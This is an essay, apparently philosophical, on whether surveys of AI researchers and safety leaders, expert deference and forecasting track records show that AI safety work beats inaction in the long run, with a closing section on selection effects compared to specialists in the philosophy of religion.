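The 2024 survey results would show whether opinion has changed since 2023. Grace said in October 2025 that they were "coming soon", but AI Impacts has not posted them on its blog. The newest published figures therefore date from October 2023, before most of the recent progress in AI.

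### Who answered

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts identified about 21,800 people who had published at any of six venues in 2022, and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them. Of these, 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%, compared with 17% for the 2022 survey. Only about half of the 2023 respondents received the question about safety research, because AI Impacts assigned most questions at random to keep the survey short.

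With a response rate of 15%, the true share of researchers who want more safety research could in principle be anywhere from about 11%, if none of those who did not reply want more, to about 96%, if all of them do. The likely size of the error depends on whether people's opinions affected their decision to take part.

Grace and colleagues tried to prevent nonresponse bias by offering each person $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, sending at least four reminders, and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". They also looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.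 Most of these characteristics had no statistically significant association with respondents' forecasts about advanced AI.

These checks compare demographic groups' views on when advanced AI will arrive and how well it will turn out. They do not directly test the answers about safety research, but a rough calculation can. When asked how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, 10.3% of respondents chose "a great deal". If all of these people were especially committed to AI safety and wanted more safety research, removing them would lower support from 70% to about 67%. Such people would have to make up 40% of respondents for removing them to lower support to 50%. So safety enthusiasts are unlikely to have created the majority by responding in large numbers, though familiarity with safety ideas may still be associated with concern in subtler ways.

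### How much the wording mattered

The researchers often worded the same question differently for random groups, and the answers sometimes differed widely. They asked half the respondents for the year by which AI would have a given chance of outperforming humans at every task, and the other half for the chance of this happening by a given year. The first group put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The combined forecast was 2047 when the question was about all tasks and 2116 when it was about all occupations, although the two events are nearly the same.

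The question about safety research did better in its only test, in which adding bias in AI models to the list of examples made no significant difference to the answers (p = 0.564). This is reassuring about that example, but the test doesn't show whether the other four examples or the comparison with current priorities affected the answers, because those stayed the same.

Researchers' support for safety work depends on what they compare it with. They support more safety research than is done now, but in 2023 they were evenly divided on whether a central safety problem was more or less valuable to work on than other problems in AI. AI Impacts had respondents read the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a very capable AI system may pursue its instructions in ways its makers never wanted. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field.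 But when asked how valuable it is to work on the problem today "compared to other problems in AI", only 31% answered "more" or "much more" valuable, and 30% answered "less" or "much less". In 2022, 27% had chosen one of the "more" answers and 40% one of the "less" answers.

### The dispute over method

The surveys' most publicised result is that the median respondent puts the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or more. This figure has drawn most of the criticism, including Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace replied to the main objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, posted in October 2025.

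Grace compares the response rate with those in an analysis of 199 surveys. The median rate there was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. AI Impacts never showed respondents most of the questions, which answers the charge that many of them skipped questions. Those who saw an ordinary question answered it 96% of the time on average, and 95% of the people who started the 2023 survey reached the end.

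Another objection is that people worried about AI were more likely to take part. Grace grants that AI safety researchers probably do respond more often, but argues that there are too few of them to matter much. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of advanced AI still gave a median of 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment. Another complaint is that funders with an interest in AI safety paid for the surveys. Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please the funders.

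Grace also concedes that experts' forecasts are inconsistent from one wording to another, that it is unclear which outcomes respondents have in mind when they give a probability for "extremely bad", and that nobody can eliminate non-response bias. In 2024 AI Impacts invited people who declined the survey to explain why. Only 12 did so, and two of them gave reasons connected with their opinions, such as not wanting long-term risks to draw attention away from other problems. This is too few replies to estimate how common such reasons are, but they show that some dissenters decline to take part.

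O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. In June and July 2024 they ran their own survey, which included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories, with up to three categories per answer. The largest were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Smaller categories included keeping AI aligned with human values or under human control (4.0%) and existential risk (3.4%).

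The response rate of O'Donovan and colleagues' survey is also disputed. They invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers and offered no payment. Of these, 7,595 started the survey, 5,318 finished it, and 4,260 were analysed after the researchers dropped those who had not ticked the consent box. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started, while Grace gives 4%, which counts only the people analysed. AI Impacts' 15% also includes people who answered only part of its survey, so 7.6% is the fairer comparison. Counting only completed surveys, the rates are about 14% for AI Impacts and 5% for O'Donovan and colleagues.

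The two surveys conflict less than people arguing over them suggest. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fraud or propaganda, because those are already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues also found that 87% of researchers think AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, which is compatible with wanting more work on the risks. Their results are more useful for showing what researchers may think of when they hear "AI safety research". Similarly, when Grace and colleagues asked about the next thirty years, more respondents (86%) thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern than any other scenario.

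### The 2026 survey of safety leaders

Most AI researchers do not specialise in safety. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on AI safety and existential risk, surveyed the people due to attend and published the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication. The sample is small and self-selected, and some respondents had already read memos circulated for the meeting.

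The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%. The mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Several respondents added that disempowerment need not be a disaster. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment might not be bad. Two people can therefore both answer 25% and disagree about how much would be lost. This kind of disagreement reversed the sign of the result in DiGiovanni's model of AI control.

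The organisers also asked whether people tackling existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to various problems "on the current margin". Respondents answered on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The most popular choice was preventing humans from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. It averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted it to get more or much more. Work on making the future better if humanity survives averaged +0.51. Preventing a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals, which is what many people mean by AI safety, averaged −0.14. Almost all of this lean towards less came from respondents who expected human-level AI after 2032.

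Respondents could name up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest.

Safety leaders who voted to move resources away from technical safety research may still think it does good, since someone who considers the work excellent but already well staffed would vote the same way. Scores on this scale, whether high or low, are therefore no evidence of whether the work is better or worse than nothing. The wording is also ambiguous, since some respondents may have imagined dividing a fixed budget and others a growing one.

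### Surveys that come closer to asking about harm

No published survey appears to have asked AI researchers or safety specialists whether safety work as a whole makes the long-run future worse than it would be without any. A few have asked related questions.

The survey closest to this topic is an informal poll by a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded a great deal of AI safety work. The foundation was launching two requests for proposals on measuring what large language models can do. The grantmaker thought that better measurements would help on balance, but might also speed up AI development. To guard against the unilateralist's curse, the grantmaker asked 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI whether funding this work would be net-positive or net-negative. The curse is the danger that when many people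 could each act alone, the most optimistic will act even if most of the others rightly expect harm.

This is the right kind of question because it compares funding the work with not funding it and allows "harmful" as an answer. But even unanimous answers would cover only two grant programmes. The poll also shows that an experienced funder saw a real possibility that well-meant work in this area would do net harm.

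AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* deals with the same worry about speeding up AI. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The researchers surveyed generally disagreed that "alignment research that has some probability of advancing capabilities should not be done". This is a very strong statement, since almost any AI research has some probability of advancing capabilities. A person could reject it and still believe that much current alignment research does more harm than good.

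In late 2022 the research organisation Rethink Priorities sent a survey to 229 people who knew about AI governance and received 107 responses. The survey, described in *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, asked how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 possible goals. It let people judge parts of the field separately, as a test of the consensus argument would have to do.

Other surveys report very high agreement on questions further from the one at issue. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts about 50 safety and governance practices for companies building advanced AI, such as assessing a model's risks before release. A majority agreed with each of the practices except one. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked 53 experts to rate the importance and tractability of technical research directions from a list of 105. All but one of the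 experts rated at least one direction both important and tractable. An expert can judge what companies should do and where research money would do the most good without forming any opinion about the far future.

### From "more" to "better than inaction"

Respondents who want society to prioritise safety research more are saying that its priority should be higher than it is now. The consensus argument is about whether to do safety work at all, and the same person could answer these two questions differently.

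The 70% who answered "more" could include people who think safety research has done harm. For example, a researcher might think it has so far mainly helped companies to sell dangerous systems, and value its total long-run effect at −5. If they expect a much larger effort to repair some of the damage and bring the total up to −2, they will answer "more", even though they believe that no safety research at all, with a value of 0, would have been better. The 22% who chose "about the same" could also include some of the field's strongest supporters, since a researcher who values the existing work at +50 but thinks anything further would be wasted will give that answer.

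The comparison with the present level is closer to what someone needs when deciding whether to fund one more project, because the rest of the field will carry on either way. But the question was about society's priorities, not any single project. Some respondents may have wanted more safety research because giving it a higher priority might also move researchers away from making AI more capable. A new project that recruits physicists would not move those researchers.

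Respondents also had to judge safety research as AI Impacts defined it, which is research whose main purpose is to reduce risk, whether or not it succeeds. This includes both projects that prevent a catastrophe and projects that accidentally speed up a dangerous technology. People who support such research presumably expect it to work more often than not, but that does not guarantee a positive expected value.

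The category is also broad. A person who wants more research on bias and has no interest in extinction can answer "more", and so can a person with the opposite priorities. In an extreme case, a different 14% of respondents might want more of each of the five examples. The category would then have 70% support, but for each activity, 86% would not want more of it. Real opinion is probably less divided than that, but the total doesn't show how divided it is. Many people regard slowing AI down as safety work, but it did not have majority support when AI Impacts asked specifically about the speed of progress. In 2023, 35% of respondents said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% said faster progress would, and 27% preferred the current speed.

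The question didn't specify a standard of value either. Greaves and MacAskill's claim and DiGiovanni's challenge both concern the total consequences of an act, for everyone it affects and however far in the future. A respondent who wants society to spend more on preventing deepfakes may be thinking of the next ten years in their own country. AI Impacts did ask separately how good or bad the long-run impact of human-level AI would be for humanity. The median respondent gave 10% to an extremely good outcome and 5% to an extremely bad one. Working out the value of safety work from these figures would require knowing how far the work changes the probabilities and what would happen in place of the outcomes it prevents, and favourable and backfire-heavy functions differ on both.

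Even if "more" is read as "better than inaction", a 70% majority is a weak basis for calling the alternative unreasonable. Of the 1,329 people who answered in 2023, about 400 did not want more safety research, including about 106 who wanted less. They were published AI researchers from the same sample as the majority, so a supporter of the consensus argument cannot treat the majority's answers as expert opinion and ignore theirs. But it would be equally wrong to assume that the 106 believe safety work backfires. Some may think it wastes money or already gets too much attention from society.

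The consensus argument also requires that informed people consider the contrary opinion unreasonable, and asking people about their own preferences cannot show whether they do. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when human-level AI would arrive, and 56% answered "a moderate amount" or "a lot". They did not ask the same question about safety research, or ask whether a colleague who wanted less of it would be unreasonable.

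## Whether anyone's judgement on the long-run value of safety work deserves deference

Even if a survey included the right question, and every AI researcher who answered thought that safety work has better long-run consequences than inaction, an outsider would have reason to agree only if the researchers were in a position to know. People often accept judgements they cannot check from doctors, engineers and weather forecasters, and in principle they could do the same for judgements about the far future. But it is hard to find anyone whose judgement about the far future is worth accepting.

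### Accepting a verdict without seeing the reasons

*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, an August 2026 essay, defends this kind of acceptance against DiGiovanni's normative premise that no one should prefer an act on impartial grounds without an argument that it has higher expected value. The essay distinguishes evidential deference from structural deference. Evidential deference means treating a better-informed person's verdict as evidence that the verdict is right, without seeing the reasons behind it. Structural deference is about how a person's own preferences fit together, in that what they prefer now should match what they would prefer if they knew more.

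The essay argues for evidential deference using the example of a sealed analysis, whose verdict a person knows but whose reasoning they cannot read. Applied to safety work, the example might involve a foundation deciding whether to fund a project. A team that has all the foundation's evidence, and much more, compares the project with inaction in far more detail than the foundation could, then seals its reasoning. The foundation learns only that the project came out ahead. It cannot name a single consequence that makes the project better, but it now has a good reason to expect that the project is better.

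The essay's case for deference applies only when all the better-informed evaluators agree, and the essay concedes that it gives no guidance when they disagree. One dissenter therefore has much the same effect as one backfire-heavy function under maximality, and the survey majorities fall far short of unanimity. The sealed analysis is also persuasive because the example stipulates that the team is better informed about the project's total consequences. In real life, somebody has to show that such a team exists.

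### What deference requires of a credal set

The classic rule of deference for someone with a single probability function is to match the expert. If they learn that a trusted forecaster puts the chance of rain at 70%, they should put it at 70% too. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, asks what the rule should be for people with credal sets and explains why copying the expert's range of credences does not work.

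The trouble comes from a puzzle by the philosopher Roger White. A person knows that a coin is fair but knows nothing about some claim, A, so their credence in A covers the whole range between 0 and 1. Jack, who knows whether A is true, paints over the coin to hide which side is heads. He then writes "A" on one side and "not A" on the other, putting the true one on the heads side. The coin lands with "A" facing up, so it has landed heads if and only if A is true. The person's credence in heads, which was exactly 1/2, now covers the same range as their credence in A. The same happens if "not A" lands facing up. Since the person can foresee this, adopting the credence of their better-informed later self would mean giving up the credence of 1/2 before the toss, even though they know the coin is fair.

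Someone who learns more can therefore end up less decided, and a better-informed person may have no verdict to offer.

Molinari's solution is to look at what the expert would choose. Suppose the expert prefers the safety project to inaction under every function in the expert's set. Under Strong Total Trust, a person who learns this must also prefer the project under every function in their own set. Weak Total Trust requires only that the person not prefer inaction, which means at least one of their functions must rank the project at least as high as inaction. Molinari pictures a black box that contains the project if the expert strictly prefers it and inaction otherwise. If there is some chance that the expert favours the project, a person with strong trust strictly prefers the box to inaction, while a person with weak trust may have no preference.

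Only strong trust helps the supporter of safety work. After the experts' endorsement, the optimistic, persuadable and sceptical functions described earlier gave the work a 0.98, 0.56 and 0.20 chance of helping. If gains and losses are equally large, this set meets the weak requirement for the choice between safety work and inaction but fails the strong one, because the sceptical function favours inaction. A set could meet the weak requirement even if ninety-nine of its hundred functions favoured inaction.

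Molinari points out that one can use a deference principle either to limit what one may believe, given that someone deserves deference, or to work out from one's beliefs whether one is treating that person as an expert. A person whose set includes the sceptical function is not treating AI researchers as experts on this question in the strong sense, and the principle does not settle whether they should.

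Molinari proves that people with credal sets strongly trust their own better-informed selves. A better-informed self has the same starting functions, updated on whichever of several mutually exclusive pieces of evidence turns out to be true. AI researchers did not start from the outsider's functions, so the proof does not cover them. *Deference Principles for Imprecise Credences* justifies deference more broadly, on the grounds that one should defer to people whose state of belief one considers better than one's own, meaning that it leads to better decisions. That standard is reasonable, but an outsider has to know whether AI researchers meet it on questions about the far future.

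People can defer to experts who doubt their own expertise. Molinari imagines three scientists, each of whom gives probability 0.8 to a different one of three possibilities and 0.1 to each of the others. "The expert" is whichever of them is most accurate, and none of them is certain of being that person. Anyone who learned that the first scientist was the most accurate could infer that the first possibility was true, so copying that scientist's 0.8 would be a mistake. A rule that requires adopting the expert's whole credal set therefore fails, but strong trust is still possible. This is helpful because a sensible authority on the far future would surely have such doubts.

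Deference requires the experts to have a strict preference, however. If a researcher's own set of reasonable probability functions includes one that gives heavy weight to the project backfiring, they have no preference between the project and inaction, so there is no preference for others to defer to.

### Whether unawareness defeats deference

DiGiovanni replies to arguments from deference principles that they do not show which act has the better expected consequences. This seems right about structural deference. In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell discusses an example from Caspar Hare that shows why. Someone finds a mountain holiday and a beach holiday so different that they prefer neither, even if one comes with an extra $20. Each ticket is in a closed bag, and one bag also contains $20. Hare argues that the person should take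 the bag with the money, even though they know they would have no preference if they saw which ticket was in which bag. Chappell concludes that a person can rationally prefer one act without expecting that they would still prefer it if they were better informed.

But the $20 is the only known difference between the bags. Safety work has known considerations on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. A rule about how present and future preferences should fit together does not settle how to weigh those considerations, whichever version of the rule is correct.

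Evidential deference is different, because a verdict from someone who has done the weighing is evidence about the consequences. A patient who learns from a good doctor that a drug will help has learned something about what the drug does, even without knowing how it works. DiGiovanni's premise allows for this. As DiGiovanni has clarified, it requires only that one "expects", perhaps through a rough and informal weighing rather than knowledge or a calculation, that an idealised version of oneself would rank the act higher. The verdict of a sealed analysis is an excellent reason to expect that.

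DiGiovanni allows other people's opinions to count, and discusses someone who gives some weight to the nearly 34,000 signatories of the Future of Life Institute's open letter in favour of pausing AI development, but still has no idea whether a pause would lower or raise existential risk. If the number of signatures rises to 40,000, the case for a pause is slightly stronger, but DiGiovanni thinks the person should remain undecided. Credal sets give the same result. If the probability functions in the set put the chance that a pause helps anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9, and the new signatures have a likelihood ratio of 1.1, the range becomes roughly 0.22 to 0.91. However, a verdict in favour of a pause from a team that is right 95% of the time, whichever answer is true, would have a ratio of 19 and raise the bottom of the range to about 0.83. The letter example therefore shows that weak testimony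 changes little, but gives no reason to disregard strong testimony.

A more serious objection is that the people who build AI systems are subject to unawareness too. The sealed analysis avoids this objection because its team is supposed to have overcome unawareness. A real researcher may strictly prefer safety work only because they use a single probability function, settling on a best guess where someone else would keep a range. An outsider who defers to them then adopts their way of handling ambiguous evidence and may learn nothing about the far future.

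In the question-and-answer thread by Tremlett and DiGiovanni, DiGiovanni accepts that some attainable amount of information and modelling would end cluelessness, even if nobody ever observed how the far future turned out. But this would be very hard, because a theory would have to capture an enormously complex web of factors and still be simple enough to use. DiGiovanni suspects that sufficiently advanced AI might manage it. Whether to defer to anyone now therefore depends mostly on what particular people know.

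### Knowledge of AI and knowledge of long-run effects

In the comments on Chappell's essay, a critic imagined an opponent called Anti-Richard, who is as well informed as Chappell but guesses that starting a nuclear war would be good on the whole, perhaps because the survivors would be more peaceful, or because aliens with better values would take over if humanity died out. The critic asked why anyone should trust Chappell over Anti-Richard. Chappell answered that no procedure could settle this, and that one has to look at the claims and judge which are more credible. That may be a good answer to a sceptic, but it does not help someone hoping to rely on experts, since a person who can judge the claims does not need to defer.

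In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between rival experts: how well they argue against each other, how many other experts agree with them, what qualified judges think of their expertise, what interests and biases they have, and how often they have been right before. Agreement and bias raise separate problems. The other three clearly support deferring to AI researchers on how AI systems work, but give much weaker support for deferring to them on whether safety work has good consequences in the long run.

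A doctorate in machine learning or a strong publication record shows that other specialists respect a person's work on AI systems. No corresponding group has established skill in judging total consequences, so nobody is in a position to certify that skill in others. Arguments are a more promising guide than credentials, because an outsider can notice when only one side has an answer to every objection. But a fluent debater can do well without being right, and an outsider who relies on the arguments is again partly judging the question for themselves.

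Goldman thought past success might be a novice's best evidence of expertise. Someone who knows no astronomy can check whether a predicted eclipse happens, and so learn that astronomers know what they are doing. It then makes sense to trust their prediction of an eclipse a century from now. Nobody can check in this way whether past safety work improved the far future.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about expert intuition. Klein had studied firefighters who made excellent snap decisions, and Kahneman had studied confident professionals who predicted badly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions under which intuition deserves trust. The environment has to be regular enough to contain cues that reliably go with certain outcomes, and the person needs long practice with good feedback to learn those cues. Chess players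 meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-term political forecasters do not. Kahneman and Klein also warned that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is sound.

Much of an AI researcher's work meets these conditions. Someone who trains models sees within hours or weeks whether a change worked, and a safety researcher can test whether a technique stops a model from producing dangerous instructions. But nobody gets feedback on whether such a technique made the next thousand years go better. Kahneman and Klein found that people in other professions are also skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. An auditor may be good with hard accounting data but poor at spotting signs of fraud, and may not notice the difference.

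Researchers know more about how much AI control work reduces the risk of a takeover than about the other inputs to DiGiovanni's model of that work. Experience with neural networks doesn't help them estimate how good a future under benevolent humans would be, and changing that value alone was enough to reverse the result in the model's first example.

Expertise can come from a well-tested theory as well as from feedback. Astronomers, for example, can predict an eclipse that nobody now alive will see, because they have such a theory of how the Sun, Earth and Moon move. A comparable theory of how AI, institutions and values develop would make deference reasonable even without observations of the far future. No one has one, so the case for deferring to AI researchers has to rest on skills they acquired elsewhere.

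### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, is the best available test of whether such skills predict good long-run judgement. The participants were 80 superforecasters, who had records of accurate forecasting, and 89 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They forecast events over periods from a few years to the rest of the century. Over several stages, they made forecasts individually and discussed them in groups, and they were rewarded for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

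The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to figures from The Economist in Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* For a catastrophe caused by AI, the figures were 12% and 2.1%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's view in four months of discussion. If the experts' concern had rested on facts the superforecasters lacked, sharing those facts should have narrowed the gap. Either the experts' knowledge was hard to put into words, or the disagreement had some other source.

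As with the surveys' extinction figures, someone who accepts the experts' 3% can still believe that a particular safety project raises it.

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the forecasts with these outcomes, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Members of the public were far less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

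Beating the public is a low standard, though. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not outperform the rule that extended the trend.

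Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
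| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four outcomes are not independent, because a single surprise, that AI improved faster than expected, accounts for all of them. If they were independent, they would be about 65 times as probable on the experts' numbers as on the superforecasters'. But anyone generally optimistic about AI capabilities would have done well on all four. The results still give some reason to trust the experts more about how fast AI will improve, a subject they work on and get feedback about.

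The institute then looked for a link between short-run accuracy and long-run concern. The correlations between accuracy and beliefs about various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If accurate forecasters had been consistently more or less worried about AI, that would have been a reason to side with them.

The tournament does not show that short-run skill is irrelevant to long-run judgement, because thirty-eight questions are a noisy measure of anyone's skill, and noise makes a real correlation look smaller. If the measure had a reliability of 0.25, for example, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.15, which is roughly the smallest that would be significant among 169 people. But supporters of safety work still have no track record of worried experts to cite.

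### From short-range accuracy to the far future

Earlier research on political forecasting also leaves the question open. In Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, a long study of political experts, specialists struggled to outperform people from other fields, and everyone's accuracy fell the further ahead they predicted. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) notes that people have drawn too strong a lesson from this. The study did not show that forecasting more than three to five years ahead is futile, and it presented no data directly on that question.

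DiGiovanni's doubt that near-term calibration carries over to the far future would remain even if AI made people much better calibrated about the next few years. In a 2026 reply to DiGiovanni, Michael Dickens argues that forecasting difficulty is a continuum from dice rolls to the far future, with geopolitics in between. Geopolitical forecasters do better than chance, even though they also work without a complete list of what could happen and nobody has a formal account of why they succeed. DiGiovanni objects that there is no direct evidence of anyone's calibration about the far future. Dickens points out that there is also no direct evidence of calibration about 2027 for a forecaster whose record ends in 2025, and people reasonably trust such forecasters anyway.

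Dickens also observes that mathematicians can often tell that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it, so people can have good judgement before they can give explicit reasons for it. This is true, but mathematicians get the feedback that Kahneman and Klein require, because they see many conjectures proved or refuted over a career and can learn which hunches to trust.

DiGiovanni accepts that the difference is one of degree, and says that the number of unfamiliar ways events could unfold matters more than the number of years. A transition to very advanced AI might be only a few years away and still be harder to predict than a century of ordinary history. The two therefore agree that forecasting skill may fade gradually, but disagree about whether enough remains to judge whether safety work is better than inaction.

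Likelihood ratios make the disagreement more exact. Suppose gains and losses are equal and the most pessimistic probability function gives safety work a 0.20 chance of helping. If an expert correctly identifies both good and bad safety work 75% of the time, their endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 3. If they are right only 51% of the time, the ratio is 1.04, and their endorsement raises the credence to about 0.21. But independent endorsements from 35 such experts would raise it just past 0.5. This supports Dickens, because many independent experts can be enough even if each has very little skill.

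If the set also contains a function on which the experts are right 49% of the time, the same 35 endorsements would lower the credence under that function from 0.20 to about 0.06. DiGiovanni worries that intuitions about large-scale consequences may track something other than the truth, such as which possibilities happen to come to mind. If the benefits of safety work are easier to think of than its worst side effects, even sensible experts could endorse harmful projects slightly more often than good ones. As with the sceptical function, it is therefore not enough that one's best guess is that the experts do better than chance.

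Chappell proposes the value correlation thesis, that acts whose visible, short-run effects are good are more likely to be good than bad in the long run. Chappell regards this as common sense, though with many exceptions, and finds it absurd to think that nuclear war is as likely to turn out well as badly. If the thesis is right, people who can judge the near-term results of safety work have at least some insight into its long-run value.

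The critic in the comments replied that this is one consideration among many, and that Chappell does not always follow it. Humanity causes immense suffering to farmed animals, yet Chappell does not conclude that human extinction would be good. The thesis is also hard to apply to AI. A safety technique that makes models more dependable has visible benefits, but so does research that makes them more capable, which supporters of safety work often consider dangerous. They would have to explain why visible benefits are a good sign for safety work but misleading for capabilities research.

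## How selection into the field changes what its agreement shows

Even if people who study AI safety closely have some insight into its long-run value, their agreement may be weak evidence of that value because of a selection effect. People rarely build a career on work they think does more harm than good. Someone who looks into AI safety and concludes that it speeds up a dangerous technology will usually do something else, so surveys of safety specialists won't include them.

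### What sixty endorsements are worth

Suppose that everyone who looks into AI safety work decides either for or against it. Each person decides in favour with probability 0.6 if the work is better than inaction and 0.4 if it is not, so each person is right more often than wrong. Everyone who decides in favour joins the field, everyone else drops the subject, and the field ends up with sixty members.

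A survey of the field will find that all sixty members favour safety work. Only people who already favoured the work joined, so the survey would find this whether the work was good or bad. Their unanimity therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind about whether the work is good.

The number of people who looked and declined would be informative. Each person who comes out in favour multiplies the odds that safety work is good by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each person who comes out against divides them by 1.5. If 100 people looked, the 40 who declined cancel 40 of the 60 endorsements. The remaining 20 give a ratio of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. The table shows the ratio for other numbers and how it changes a credence of 0.2 that the work is good.

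| People who looked | Joined | Declined | Likelihood ratio | Credence, starting from 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 40 | about 3,300 | 0.999 |
| 110 | 60 | 50 | about 58 | 0.94 |
| 120 | 60 | 60 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 130 | 60 | 70 | about 1/58 | 0.004 |
| 150 | 60 | 90 | about 1/190,000 | 0.000001 |

In the last row, the work is almost certainly bad even though sixty people with some insight have endorsed it. Sixty is the number we would expect if the work were bad, because 40% of the 150 people who looked into it would still favour it.

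An outsider can count the field's members but not the people who declined to join. Suppose the outsider has no idea how many people considered joining, and thinks the number is as likely to be between 100 and 200 as between 200 and 400, and so on for every doubling. The likelihood ratio for the field having sixty members is then exactly 1.

Things are worse for someone with a credal set. Suppose their probability functions put the chance that safety work is good anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9, and that the number of people who looked is 100 according to some functions and 150 according to others. If the set contains every combination, learning that the field has sixty members widens the range to between almost 0 and almost 1, leaving the person less decided than before.

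The calculation assumes that people judge independently, meaning that, given the truth about safety work, one person's conclusion doesn't make anyone else's more likely. If they read the same books or took each other's advice, the ratios would generally be much closer to 1.

The calculation also assumes that everyone who favours the work joins, but many people who think well of AI safety keep their old jobs. If only half of those in favour join, each decision not to join is much weaker evidence against the work, and multiplies the odds by 0.875 instead of dividing them by 1.5. The break-even number of people who looked at the work rises from 120 to about 242. If 150 people looked, the odds are about 220,000 to 1 in favour of safety work, rather than 190,000 to 1 against it. We therefore need to know why people stayed out as well as how many did.

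The February 2026 survey of safety leaders has the same limitation as the survey in the model. A higher response rate would not have fixed this, because the people who declined to enter the field were never on the list. The consensus argument also excludes them if it defines "informed people" as those who work on AI safety. Someone who studied the question for a year and decided not to enter the field would then not count, even if they studied it as carefully as anyone who did.

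### Philosophers of religion

Nobody appears to have measured how strongly selection operates in AI safety, but there is some evidence from the philosophy of religion. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report a 2020 survey of 1,785 philosophers. Excluding those who gave some other answer, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion endorsed theism, compared with 17% of other philosophers. This gap and a similar one on whether a designer explains why the universe is suited to life (74% against 13%) were by far the largest between specialists and non-specialists in the survey.

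Philosophers who specialise in religion are more likely than other philosophers to believe in God. If specialists deserve deference, this looks like a strong reason to believe, but most atheists will reply that believers are more likely to take up the subject. Bourget and Chalmers say there is perhaps a case for giving specialists' opinions extra weight where specialising changed those opinions, but that their data do not show whether the specialising or the opinions came first.

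In *Religious disagreement*, De Cruz reports a survey of 518 philosophers in late 2014, in which theists made up 60.5% of the philosophers of religion and 15% of the others. Only 17.6% of all respondents reported a significant change in their religious outlook since graduate school, so De Cruz concluded that the gap was probably due to self-selection. If God exists, the philosophy of religion is a central part of philosophy, but to an atheist it may matter no more than the philosophy of music or sport. Similarly, AI safety is one of the most important subjects in the world to someone who expects AI to threaten humanity, but a minor speciality to someone who does not.

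In a later survey, *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, De Cruz (2018) looked more closely at belief before and after study, analysing 139 sets of answers from philosophers of religion to open questions. Asked why they had chosen the field, 43.9% mentioned their religious upbringing, identity or experience. Seventeen people (12.2%) had gone from religious belief to nonbelief, often as undergraduates. One had started university as a theist and lost that belief while reading David Hume's *Dialogues*. Thirteen people (9.4%) had gone from nonbelief to belief.

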